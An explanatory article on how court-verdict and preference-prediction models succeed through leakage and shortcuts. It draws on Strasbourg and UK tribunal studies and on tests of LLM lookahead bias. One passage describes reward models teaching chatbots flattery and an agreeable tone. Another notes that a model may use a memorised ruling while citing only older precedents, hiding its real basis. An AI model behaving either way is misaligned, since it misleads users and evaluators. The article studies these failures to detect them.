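# When Predicting a Human Verdict Succeeds for the Wrong Reasons

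## What does it mean to predict a verdict for the wrong reasons?

In verdict prediction, a machine learning model estimates how a person or panel decided a case, or will decide it. The verdict may be a court's ruling, an official's decision to grant or refuse asylum, a vote, or a reader's choice between two chatbot answers. Litigants and their lawyers would like such predictions before they go to court. AI companies already produce them in bulk, because a model that predicts which answers people prefer can be used to train other models.

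The merits of a case are the considerations that the people judging it say they base their decision on, or that the rules require them to use. A model can match most of the verdicts on record without using the merits. For example, a tribunal that hears a claim of unfair dismissal has to ask why the employer dismissed the worker and whether the procedure was fair. A model might instead rely on a phrase that tribunals use mainly when they reject a claim. Its output would agree with the record, but it would be of no use to a worker still waiting for a hearing, because the tribunal would not yet have written its decision.

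### Training and scoring

Researchers start with a collection of past cases, each with an input, usually text, and a label, which is the recorded verdict. They split the collection at random, adjust a model until its outputs fit the labels in one part, and score it on the other. This guards against memorisation but not against a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection, because a random split leaves the pattern in both parts.

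Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. It can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the others, so many studies report macro-F1, which computes a score from 0 to 1 for each outcome (balancing false alarms against misses) and then averages the scores with equal weight. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses macro-F1 for a collection of UK employment claims of which 48.8% failed, 39.5% succeeded and 11.7% ended in some other way. On those claims, a model that always predicted "loss" would have an accuracy of about 49% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22. AUC, which applies to models that rank cases, is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

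All of these measures compare answers with labels, but a model can reach the same answers by quite different rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes were no longer confined to those corners, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would have fitted the original pictures just as well, and so would a count of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which of these rules the network was using.

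Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data similar to its training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For verdicts, the definition has to be slightly wider, covering any feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being part of the merits. Some of these features keep predicting well in new cases, which is one reason they are hard to deal with.

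### Reward models

Chatbot developers collect verdicts of a simpler kind. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developers train a reward model on these choices. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

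P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen; if A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty, -log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people actually made. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

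Anything that tends to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answers therefore lowers the penalty. If people mostly chose the longer answer, a bonus for length will lower the penalty, whatever their reasons were. Ye and colleagues treat length, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's opinions as shortcuts in this sense.

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the reward model matter more at this step because they can change how the chatbot writes. If the reward model overrates length, the chatbot will tend to write longer answers. A court model that overrates a phrase makes some bad forecasts, but it doesn't change how often the phrase appears in court papers.

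### How a cue comes to go with a verdict

The most useful way to sort wrong reasons is by what caused the link between cue and verdict, because the cause largely determines how to fix the problem.

Sometimes a model predicts a verdict from information that exists only because somebody already knows the outcome, a problem called label leakage. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a case from IBM, where they wanted to predict which companies would buy certain products. They added text from the companies' websites, which seemed very useful. But the purchases were in the past and the websites were current, and the name of a product such as Websphere often appeared on the site of a company that had already bought it. A model would use the word to predict a purchase, when the word was most likely there because of the purchase. Court judgments carry the same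 risk because judges write or finalise them after the decision. Watson and colleagues list the phrase "respondents failed to" as one giveaway of the outcome.

To prevent label leakage, Rosset and colleagues propose fixing the moment at which the prediction would be made and using only what the record contained by then, without later updates. For verdicts, this rule separates outcome forecasting, which uses only material that existed before the decision, from outcome classification, which assigns a verdict to a text written after the verdict was known. Researchers often can't get the earlier material, and then they can only look for details that reveal the outcome and delete them. Rosset and colleagues did this with the product names and warned that subtler traces might remain.

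In other cases the cue is a construction artefact, linked to the verdict by how the dataset was made. The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancer in mammograms from 1,712 patients. The winners, Rosset and colleagues, noticed that patients' identification numbers predicted the disease. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, but in only 1.7% of the 1,044 with numbers above four million. The team suspected that the organisers had merged records from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had drawn on different time periods to obtain more positive cases. The pattern also held in the test data, which had the same origin.

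A cut-off date may do little to prevent such an artefact, since the number can be in the file before anyone examines the scan. Rebuilding the collection so that positive and negative cases come from the same sources helps more, as does testing the model on cases that someone else gathered in another way. Rosset and colleagues add that a model could legitimately have used the numbers if they had indicated regions where cancer is actually more common, though a direct record of the region would be better.

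The remaining cues, called extraneous influences here, did affect the human judge but are not among the merits. Suppose that some asylum officers grant asylum far more often than others on similar files, or that people who compare chatbot answers favour a confident tone. The officer's name is an identity cue, a feature that reveals who judged, who was judged or who wrote the text. The tone is a style cue. Either would be a true cause of the verdict, so applying a cut-off date would not remove it. It would also appear in newly collected data, and it would still help predict new verdicts for as long as the judges kept their habits.

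How to handle an extraneous influence depends on the purpose of the prediction. A lawyer who wants to know a client's chances should keep the officer's name in the model. An authority that let the model decide cases would be copying the officers' habits into its own decisions, and a company that trained a chatbot on people's preference for confident answers would get a chatbot that sounds confident. Removing the cue will usually lower the measured accuracy, because the labels reflect the same influence. In medicine and other safety-critical work, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, the aim may be to improve on human judgment rather than reproduce it.

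Real cases can combine these causes. In a second 2008 contest, run by the operations-research society INFORMS, entrants had to identify hospital records of pneumonia from which the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. The deletion left gaps, so a test record marked as medical but with no condition listed was certain to be a positive case. The diagnosis had therefore shaped the input through the edit meant to hide it. Rosset and colleagues estimated that these gaps alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the contest's runner-up and 0.88 for their own winning entry. Their software also reached 0.88 without any feature built to exploit the gaps, apparently because it had detected them automatically. Deleting the outcome from court judgments before training a model carries a similar risk.

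### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of past tribunal files, claimants win half the time. A phrase that always reveals the correct outcome appears in 60% of the files. Using only the merits stated in the files, a model can get 65% of cases right, whether or not the phrase is present. Files from undecided cases do not contain the phrase.

| Model | Past files | Live files |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the phrase, otherwise the merits | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 86% | 65% |
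| Uses the phrase, otherwise guesses | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% | 50% |
| Uses the merits only | 65% | 65% |

The model that has learned nothing about employment law scores six points below the best model on past files and fifteen points above the merits-only model. A researcher who picked models by test score would discard the merits-only model, even though it does as well as any on live files. The distortion grows as the phrase appears in more past files. If it appeared in 90% of them, the two models that use it would score 96.5% and 95%, a difference easily mistaken for noise.

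The 65% in the top row is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that the model learned the merits as thoroughly as it would have without the phrase, even though it can classify most of the training cases from the phrase alone. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this kind of training selects any feature that is enough to separate the classes in the given dataset.

The cue could have the same record in past files for other reasons. If it is a construction artefact, it may well appear in live files too, but it will no longer predict the verdict. If it appears in 60% of them and is right half the time, the model that combines cue and merits scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 56%, which is worse than the 65% it would score on the merits alone. If the cue is an extraneous influence, such as the name of a judge whose rulings always go one way, it stays as common and as predictive as before,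 and the model still scores 86%. A trial on live cases would therefore expose the leak and the artefact, but not the model's reliance on the judge's name.

### From Clever Hans to leakage in science

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning existed. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed able to read, count and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with number cards, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number on the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he gave 89% correct answers when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found that questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward as soon as the horse reached the right number of taps.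 In modern terms this was label leakage, since the jerk occurred only because the questioner knew the answer.

An earlier round of the blinder tests shows how only partly removing a cue can mislead. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. The horse got 72% of those doubtful trials right, against 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly did not see the questioner. Hans's owner had counted doubtful trials as blind ones. By that count, Hans would have appeared to answer correctly about half the time without seeing the questioner, and one would have concluded that he did not need to look.

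The name later passed into machine learning, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. They computed which pixels contributed to its answers and found that it relied mainly on a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag markedly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. A neural network that also scored well on the same benchmark based its answers on the horse and rider.

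Work on leakage developed separately, among people who built predictive models for business and for competitions. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that the modeller should not have. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found surveys from 17 scientific fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Leakage can reverse a finding. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks in studies of civil war, complex models no longer did substantively better than decades-old statistical ones.

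Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than label leakage, distinguishing eight types that include testing a model on its own training data and placing the same patient in both the training and the test set. Most of these are procedural errors that a careful outsider can spot. The type closest to label leakage is the use of illegitimate features, which they don't divide further because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular field. Their example is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor would see the problem at once, but spotting a similar problem in a court file takes someone who knows which documents exist at which stage of a case. The record in law is poor. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review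 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions, of which only 12 actually predicted them.

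## Do court-outcome models forecast the verdict or read it?

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints, mostly from individuals, that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For each article of the Convention it examines, the court finds either a violation or no violation. It publishes its judgments online in a fixed format, so researchers can collect both texts and labels. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used these judgments in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), which they describe as the first systematic study of predicting the court's decisions from text alone.

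The researchers gathered 584 cases in English, of which 250 concerned torture or degrading treatment (Article 3), 80 the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and 254 private and family life (Article 8). The court had found a violation in half the cases under each article. A judgment sets out the procedure, facts and legal arguments, then announces the outcome in its operative provisions. The researchers removed the operative provisions and counted the 2,000 most frequent n-grams (runs of one to four words) in the other sections. They also grouped n-grams that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine, a simple classifier, then learned a weight for each n-gram or topic. Positive weights counted towards a violation and negative weights against it, and the sum determined the prediction.

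The best combination was the topics plus the part of the facts called "the circumstances of the case", which gave the right outcome in 79% of held-out cases on average, against 50% for guessing. The circumstances alone gave 76%, and the section on the law only 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw in this some support for legal realism, the view that judges in hard cases respond more to the facts than to legal rules. They were cautious because 360 of the 584 cases had no law section. They attributed the missing sections to cases that the court had declared inadmissible, which counted as non-violations. But the dataset held only 292 non-violations, so at least 68 violation cases must have lacked the section too, perhaps because the software failed to find it.

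The larger difficulty is that the court itself writes the circumstances. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court decides which facts are relevant and that its wording may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They thought the harm was limited, though, because the court mostly takes its facts from national courts that have already heard the complaint and has to present them in a way that looks impartial. Based on a brief look at many cases, they added that the parties seldom dispute the facts, only their legal significance.

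These reasons make crude slanting unlikely, but a classifier can also use differences in what summaries include, even when they are all accurate and neutral in tone. A court that is about to find a prison cell inhumane has good reason to state its floor area, while a court that is about to reject the complaint as too late may leave the figure out. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the parties' applications and briefs. They used the published text as a rough stand-in and said that its similarity to those documents still needed testing.

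The dataset also still included arguments of the court that referred to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021). An earlier study from Medvedeva's group corrected this and reached an average accuracy of 75% over nine articles. The four-point difference does not measure the effect of the correction, because the set of articles also changed.

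### The same cases, before and after the ruling

In machine learning, a model predicts a label whenever it produces one for an item it did not see in training, even if the label has been public for years. Lawyers use the word for future rulings. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, therefore distinguish between outcome forecasting, outcome classification (which they call outcome-based judgement categorisation) and outcome identification, which means finding the stated outcome in the full text of a judgment, for example to compile statistics. Training a model on old judgments and testing it on newer ones is still classification, because the court also wrote the newer ones after it had decided.

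The Strasbourg court publishes documents, which lawyers call communicated cases, that allow a direct comparison of classification with forecasting. For roughly 15–20% of applications, the court sends the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, together with questions. In a Hungarian case from 2014, for example, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court often issues these documents years before it rules.

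Medvedeva and colleagues matched the communicated cases to the final rulings by application number. They trained each model twice on the same cases, once on the early summaries and once on the facts sections of the final documents, and then tested it on rulings from a later year. They labeled a case "violation" if the court had found at least one violation. The "no violation" label included complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits.

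One model was a support vector machine much like the one from 2016. The others were small language models, which researchers first train on large amounts of text and then adjust to a task. H-BERT processed the first eight facts one by one and combined the results. LEGAL-BERT, whose initial training used legal texts, took in only 512 tokens, or word pieces. The table gives macro-F1 by the year of the test cases.

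| Model and input | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| H-BERT, early summary | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| LEGAL-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| LEGAL-BERT, early summary | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Support vector machine, final facts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
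| Support vector machine, early summary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored 0.11 to 0.30 higher on the final facts than on the early summaries. The language models clearly beat the support vector machine on the final facts but not on the summaries, where LEGAL-BERT came last every year. The summaries apparently lacked whatever the language models had learned to exploit. Forecast scores hardly changed even though the training set grew from 640 cases for the 2016 test to 1,806 for the 2019 test.

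The final facts were slightly longer than the summaries, at about 2,000 words against 1,800. Medvedeva and colleagues tested whether this mattered by cutting text from the middle of the final facts until the lengths matched. The support vector machine then scored 0.77 for 2018 and 0.83 for 2019, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 on the full text, so length does not explain the gap. Its 100 most heavily weighted n-grams were also longer in the final facts, averaging 2.5 words against 1.4 in the summaries, which would fit a model that had learned set formulas in the court's writing.

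### What the gap measures

Medvedeva and colleagues think the result suggests that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. The experiment can't establish this on its own, because the documents differ in more than their date. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side. The government then replies, the court investigates, and the facts in the final judgment cover both accounts. Suppose the government shows that it has already paid the applicant compensation. That fact will appear in the judgment and help a model, but it doesn't leak the verdict, because the lawyers on both sides knew it before the ruling. H-BERT's gap of 0.28 in 2019 therefore combines the effects of wording shaped by the verdict and evidence added after the case was communicated, in unknown proportions.

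Evidence from another setting suggests that the missing information could matter a good deal. Medvedeva and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. Using the text of the complaint, the models reached a weighted F1 score of at most 0.52, and adding details such as the lawyer's history raised this only to 0.55. Adding the codes that intake staff assign to each allegation raised it to 0.70. Staff assigned those codes before the decision, so information gathered while a complaint is being processed can produce a gain of that size. However, the codes are a human assessment of the complaint and may already contain part of the answer.

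The one-sidedness of the summaries should make non-violations especially hard to forecast, and Medvedeva and colleagues report that models using the summaries did predict violations better. Some of that difference arises because violations made up 58% of the 2019 test set, so even a coin toss would have had an F1 of 0.54 on violations and 0.46 on non-violations. The gap was smaller than that for H-BERT (0.67 and 0.61), but larger for the support vector machine (0.73 and 0.57) and LEGAL-BERT (0.68 and 0.52). The absence of the state's side probably accounts for part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

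The "no violation" group also mixes full judgments with decisions on admissibility. If the court describes facts differently in those two kinds of document, a model could use the difference to predict the label without understanding the dispute. A cleaner experiment would add the government's written reply to the early summary. If scores then came close to those for the final facts, missing information would be the main cause of the gap between them. If scores barely changed, the main cause would be the court's wording.

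In 2020 the gap disappeared because scores on the final facts fell sharply. H-BERT recognised only 38% of violations, down from 93% a year earlier, although it still recognised 92% of non-violations. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the mix of countries, the format and the court's policies, found nothing unusual and called the year an anomaly. Scores for forecasts from the early summaries of the same cases fell by only 0.03 or 0.04. If the disputes themselves had changed, scores on both versions should have fallen sharply, so the cause more likely lies in the final texts or in how the software processed them. The court may have stopped using wording that gave away the verdict, but a processing error could also explain the drop.

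### How much of the field forecasts anything

In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers published in English between 2014 and August 2023, including 78 on Chinese courts and at least 27 on the Strasbourg court. They asked whether each model's input would have been available before the ruling and found only 12 suitable studies, seven of which used text. They could not tell for three other papers, which relied on private data.

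Accuracy in the suitable studies ranged from 56% to 79%, while papers that used text from judgments had reported up to 98% for Strasbourg and 99% for French courts. Only one text-based forecaster passed 70%, reaching 75% on communicated cases, and the 2021 experiment found 65% to 68% on similar but fewer cases. Models using plaintiffs' claims reached 67% in one American study, and models using complaint documents reached 61% in another. This comparison also suggests leakage, but it is weaker evidence than the paired experiment because the studies cover different courts and different kinds of outcome.

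Medvedeva and McBride also explain why the facts in a judgment are a poor substitute for what the parties know beforehand. Each side revises its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may say something new at the hearing. Before writing the facts section, the court has already settled much of the case by choosing between conflicting accounts and deciding which legal rules are relevant. It then reports only the facts that bear on those rules.

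Kapoor and colleagues, drawing on this survey, describe the fault more starkly, as models receiving judgment text that includes the verdict. Most of the papers use only the facts section, though some add the court's reasoning, and the survey's main objection is to how the court has selected and told those facts. A researcher can delete the sentence that announces a verdict, but it is much harder to undo a selection that runs through the whole account.

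Medvedeva and McBride don't object to training on judgments, provided that the test uses material from before the decision. They think the most dependable test would be to collect documents for pending cases and wait for the rulings. The website JURI SAYS came close to this. According to *JURI SAYS*, a profile by the Brussels research project COHUBICOL, the system retrained every month on past communicated cases and predicted the next month's Strasbourg rulings. Its accuracy was around 70%. However, the site showed its predictions only after the rulings were out, so applicants could not consult them while waiting, and outsiders could not check that the predictions were made first.

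### Predicting from the evidence

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) propose a way to forecast rulings without the court's facts. A model first reads the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence and predicts the facts a judge would probably establish. It then predicts the ruling from those predicted facts and the original material. Predicting the facts is harder than summarising, because the evidence is fragmentary and the parties' items often contradict each other. In a rent dispute, for instance, the landlord's papers and the tenant's messages may give different dates for when the tenant moved out.

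The team tested this on 657 Chinese civil cases containing 1,630 claims. Legal experts had labelled each claim as fully supported, partly supported or rejected, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 38.7% of the time. Four general-purpose language models averaged 46.7% accuracy from the evidence alone, 48.2% with predicted facts and 50.5% with the facts the court had established. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 50.8%, 52.6% and 56.4% in the same three conditions. Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts closes 38.5% of the accuracy gap between using the evidence alone and using the established facts. That figure is correct, but the gain is 1.4 percentage points out of 3.7.

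Predicted facts helped mostly in cases where only the plaintiff had submitted evidence, raising the average from 51.6% to 54.4%. When the defendant had submitted evidence too, the average rose only from 43.6% to 44.1%, and even with the court's own facts it reached only 45.9%. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may weigh conflicting evidence better. The 2024 models also tended to favour whichever party's evidence came last. Among cases with evidence from both sides, 17.2% ended in a complete loss for the plaintiff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that outcome 1.8% of the time when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18.4% of the time when the defendant's did.

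A gap of under four points is small compared with the Strasbourg gap. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues only gave their models instructions, whereas the Strasbourg models trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled cases and could learn which of the court's phrases go with which outcome. Another is that the evidence lists were not independent of the rulings. No public collection of the original evidence was available, so the team used GPT-4o to extract the lists from published judgments, in which the court had already summarised the evidence. The method would suit real forecasting, but this test still relied on text written after the verdict.

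### Verdicts in the training data

Choosing the right input documents may not be enough when the predictor is a large language model. Suppose a researcher shows the model only what the parties filed before a 2023 decision. If the model was trained on web text collected up to 2025, its training data may include the judgment, news reports about it or later rulings that cite it. This problem is usually called lookahead bias, and Watson and colleagues raise it about public court data in general. The previous section's rule, to fix the moment of prediction and use nothing later, must therefore apply to the model's training data as well as its input. Choosing a case decided after the training cutoff removes the risk that the model has memorized the outcome, but if the input is the facts section of the judgment, the task is still classification.

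Current models can recall a great deal of case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested them on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice exercise in which a model reads a passage from an American court opinion and picks the holding, or legal conclusion, of the case that the passage cites. Shown only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and a model called pplx-decider 71.2%, against 20% for guessing. But when pplx-decider had the full passage, replacing the case names and citations with invented ones lowered its score only from 90.1% to 89.4%, so it seldom needed to recall the cases for this exercise. However, invented names leave the details of a dispute in place, so a model might still recognise a famous case from its facts. Choosing a holding to fit a passage is also easier to do without memory than forecasting who will win.

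Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a model's forecast error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, quantify this for backtests, in which researchers ask a model about a past event as if it had not yet happened. They measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a model without leaked knowledge would give a claimant a 40% chance, and the claimant wins, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the error by (1 - w)². The absolute reduction is largest when the forecast without leakage would have been badly wrong, so leakage lowers a model's measured error most on surprising verdicts.

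To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B on the same material, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. With one document per question, the copy trained on the outcomes had an average error about 0.01 lower than the other copy's, and with 64 documents the difference was 0.063. At 64 documents, the effect was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. A widely reported ruling that surprised observers would carry both risks, because the training data could contain many documents stating the outcome and the outcome would have been hard to predict.

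#### Testing on either side of the cutoff

The standard test for such leakage compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Kapoor and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. They regard a sudden drop like this as strong evidence of memorisation, but they don't think its absence proves there was no leakage.

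Zhang and Stadie show that a difference in scores can also suggest memorisation where there is none. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the period just before its cutoff than about later months, so its forecasts get worse with time even if it has memorised no answers. When they scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after each model's cutoff, four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061. Scores alone can't show whether leaked information caused a difference, because nobody observes the error a model would have made without it. If a model's average error before the cutoff is 0.15, its error without leaked information could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and more questions of the same kind will not narrow that range.

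The missing evidence has to come from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, because they assume that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop at once. They also compare the model with another whose training makes it a clean reference for the same questions. When they compared four leading models with near-clean references, none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. A separate comparison of GPT-5.5 with real-time forecasts from related models found a significant jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. The four-model comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and date, so it might have missed an effect as large as the one from the 64 planted documents.

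Those were general forecasting questions. For court decisions, *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from the court registries of several countries, found no sign that models were more accurate on decisions they could have seen in training. According to the paper, this result limits how much memorisation could have helped but does not rule it out. Only two of the models had published training cutoffs early enough to make every 2025 decision new to them. By Zhang and Stadie's argument, equal accuracy before and after the cutoff would not rule out memorisation in the other models, because the older cases might have been harder and memorisation might have made up the difference.

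#### Suppressing what the model remembers

Another approach is to keep later knowledge out of the model's reasoning and see whether its forecasts get worse. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's written explanation into claims and use outside sources to establish when each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one contributes to the forecast. Their leakage rate is the share of the total contribution that comes from claims nobody could have known on the date of the supposed forecast.

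Zhang and colleagues applied this to 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, setting the forecast date between the oral argument and the decision. Qwen3.5-35B, instructed only to respect that date, scored 0.815 (1 minus the squared error) with a leakage rate of 11.7%. A system that searched for earlier sources and rejected claims from after the date cut the rate to 5.9% and scored 0.818. When the task was to rank shares by their returns in the first months of the pandemic, the same system lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.613. They conclude that leaked knowledge adds little in law, because rulings rest on statutes and precedents that are available long before the decision.

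The result is encouraging, but the test was not very sensitive. Always answering 50% would score 0.75, and always answering 70% would score 0.79 if petitioners won 70% of the cases. With 100 cases and scores this close to such baselines, a moderate benefit from memory would be hard to see. The method also examines only what the model writes. A model that has memorized a ruling can justify it entirely with old precedents, and every claim would pass the check. The leak would then survive and the score would stay the same, as it would if there had been no leak.

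*TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, to train a model to reason only from evidence available before a given date. Across share rankings, salary estimates and legal outcomes, this reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The training aims to change how the model uses its knowledge, but the later facts remain stored in it, so the model could still rely on a memory of the verdict without mentioning it.

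Web search can reveal the outcome to a model that has never seen it. Zhang and colleagues also tested general questions whose answers came after every model's cutoff, and let the models search for pages published before the forecast date. Between 16.7% and 18.5% of the weight in the models' reasoning still rested on information from after that date. This can happen because search engines often have the wrong date for a page, and site owners update old pages. A lawyer's tool that looks up background on a decided case would have the same problem in a backtest.

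The choice of cases can also leak information about outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write backtest questions already know what happened, and their choice of questions can reflect that knowledge. A collection of past rulings leaves out disputes that were settled, withdrawn, or still pending, although nobody could have known at filing which disputes those would be. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which researchers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. For courts, that would mean selecting cases by filing date and following all of them until they end.

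Recording forecasts before the court rules would avoid all these problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* considers this the ideal test but notes that it can take months or years. In Strasbourg, where years often pass between the communication of a case and the judgment, the model would probably be obsolete before anyone could score its forecasts.

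## How much accuracy survives when the giveaway wording is removed?

Researchers who have only published judgments can try to delete the wording that gives the verdict away. Watson and colleagues did this with decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Deleting the giveaways before training lowered their best model's macro-F1 by less than one point on a 0-to-100 scale, and they concluded that models can still extract "genuine legal signals" from judgments. The loss could be small because the rest of the text reflects the merits, or because it contains the same giveaways in other words.

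### How the tribunal test works

The dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, since one judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the models received a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, and a description of the claim in a few words, such as "discrimination due to age". The summaries came from *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), which used the language model GPT-4 to write them. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.1, extracted the claim descriptions from the judgments.

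DeepSeek also labelled the 32,030 training claims as wins, losses or "other", which covers interim results such as an order for more evidence. Claims that the worker withdrew or settled counted as losses, although no tribunal had decided their merits. A legal expert read the full judgments to label the remaining 1,128 claims, which served as the test set. No case had claims in both sets.

Neither text existed before the ruling. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full judgment and asked in a single prompt for the facts, the claims, the outcome and the reasons. They withheld the outcome and the reasons from the prediction models, but GPT-4 had both in its input when it reduced a judgment of several pages to one paragraph of facts. Its choice of facts could therefore depend on the outcome, and the tribunal may already have been selective about which facts to include in the judgment.

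Two doctoral students specialising in employment law read the same texts as the models. They predicted each outcome and marked the claims whose outcome the text gave away. They marked 289 of the 1,128 claims (25.6%), counting any claim that either student marked. They were instructed to choose "none" when the text did not state the outcome explicitly, so the 839 "clean" claims probably include some with subtler hints.

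The best model, one of the simplest, learned from the training claims how strongly each of the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases (trigrams) predicted each outcome. It scored 62.27, compared with 47 for DeepSeek with instructions alone, 54 for DeepSeek with five examples, and about 51 for the law students.

Nearly all the trained models did substantially better on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception was a model that counted single words, which scored one point lower on the leaky claims. Watson and colleagues explain that a giveaway such as "judgment for claimant" means little once it is split into separate words. The exception also helps to rule out the possibility that the leaky claims were just easier cases, because the single-word model should then have done better on them too.

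### Three experiments with 200 phrases

To find the phrases responsible, the team used DeepSeek to classify each of the 5,000 trigrams by whether it plausibly disclosed the tribunal's decision, without giving it the outcomes or the trigram model's weights. DeepSeek flagged 200 (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The flagged phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights. The team then ran three experiments on the trigram model.

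| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All | All except the flagged | 60.85 |
| All except the flagged | All except the flagged | 61.62 |

Training a model on the flagged phrases alone tests whether those phrases are enough to predict outcomes. They largely are, since always answering "loss" would score only about 22. This result doesn't show how much the full model depends on them, because that model can also use 4,800 other phrases.

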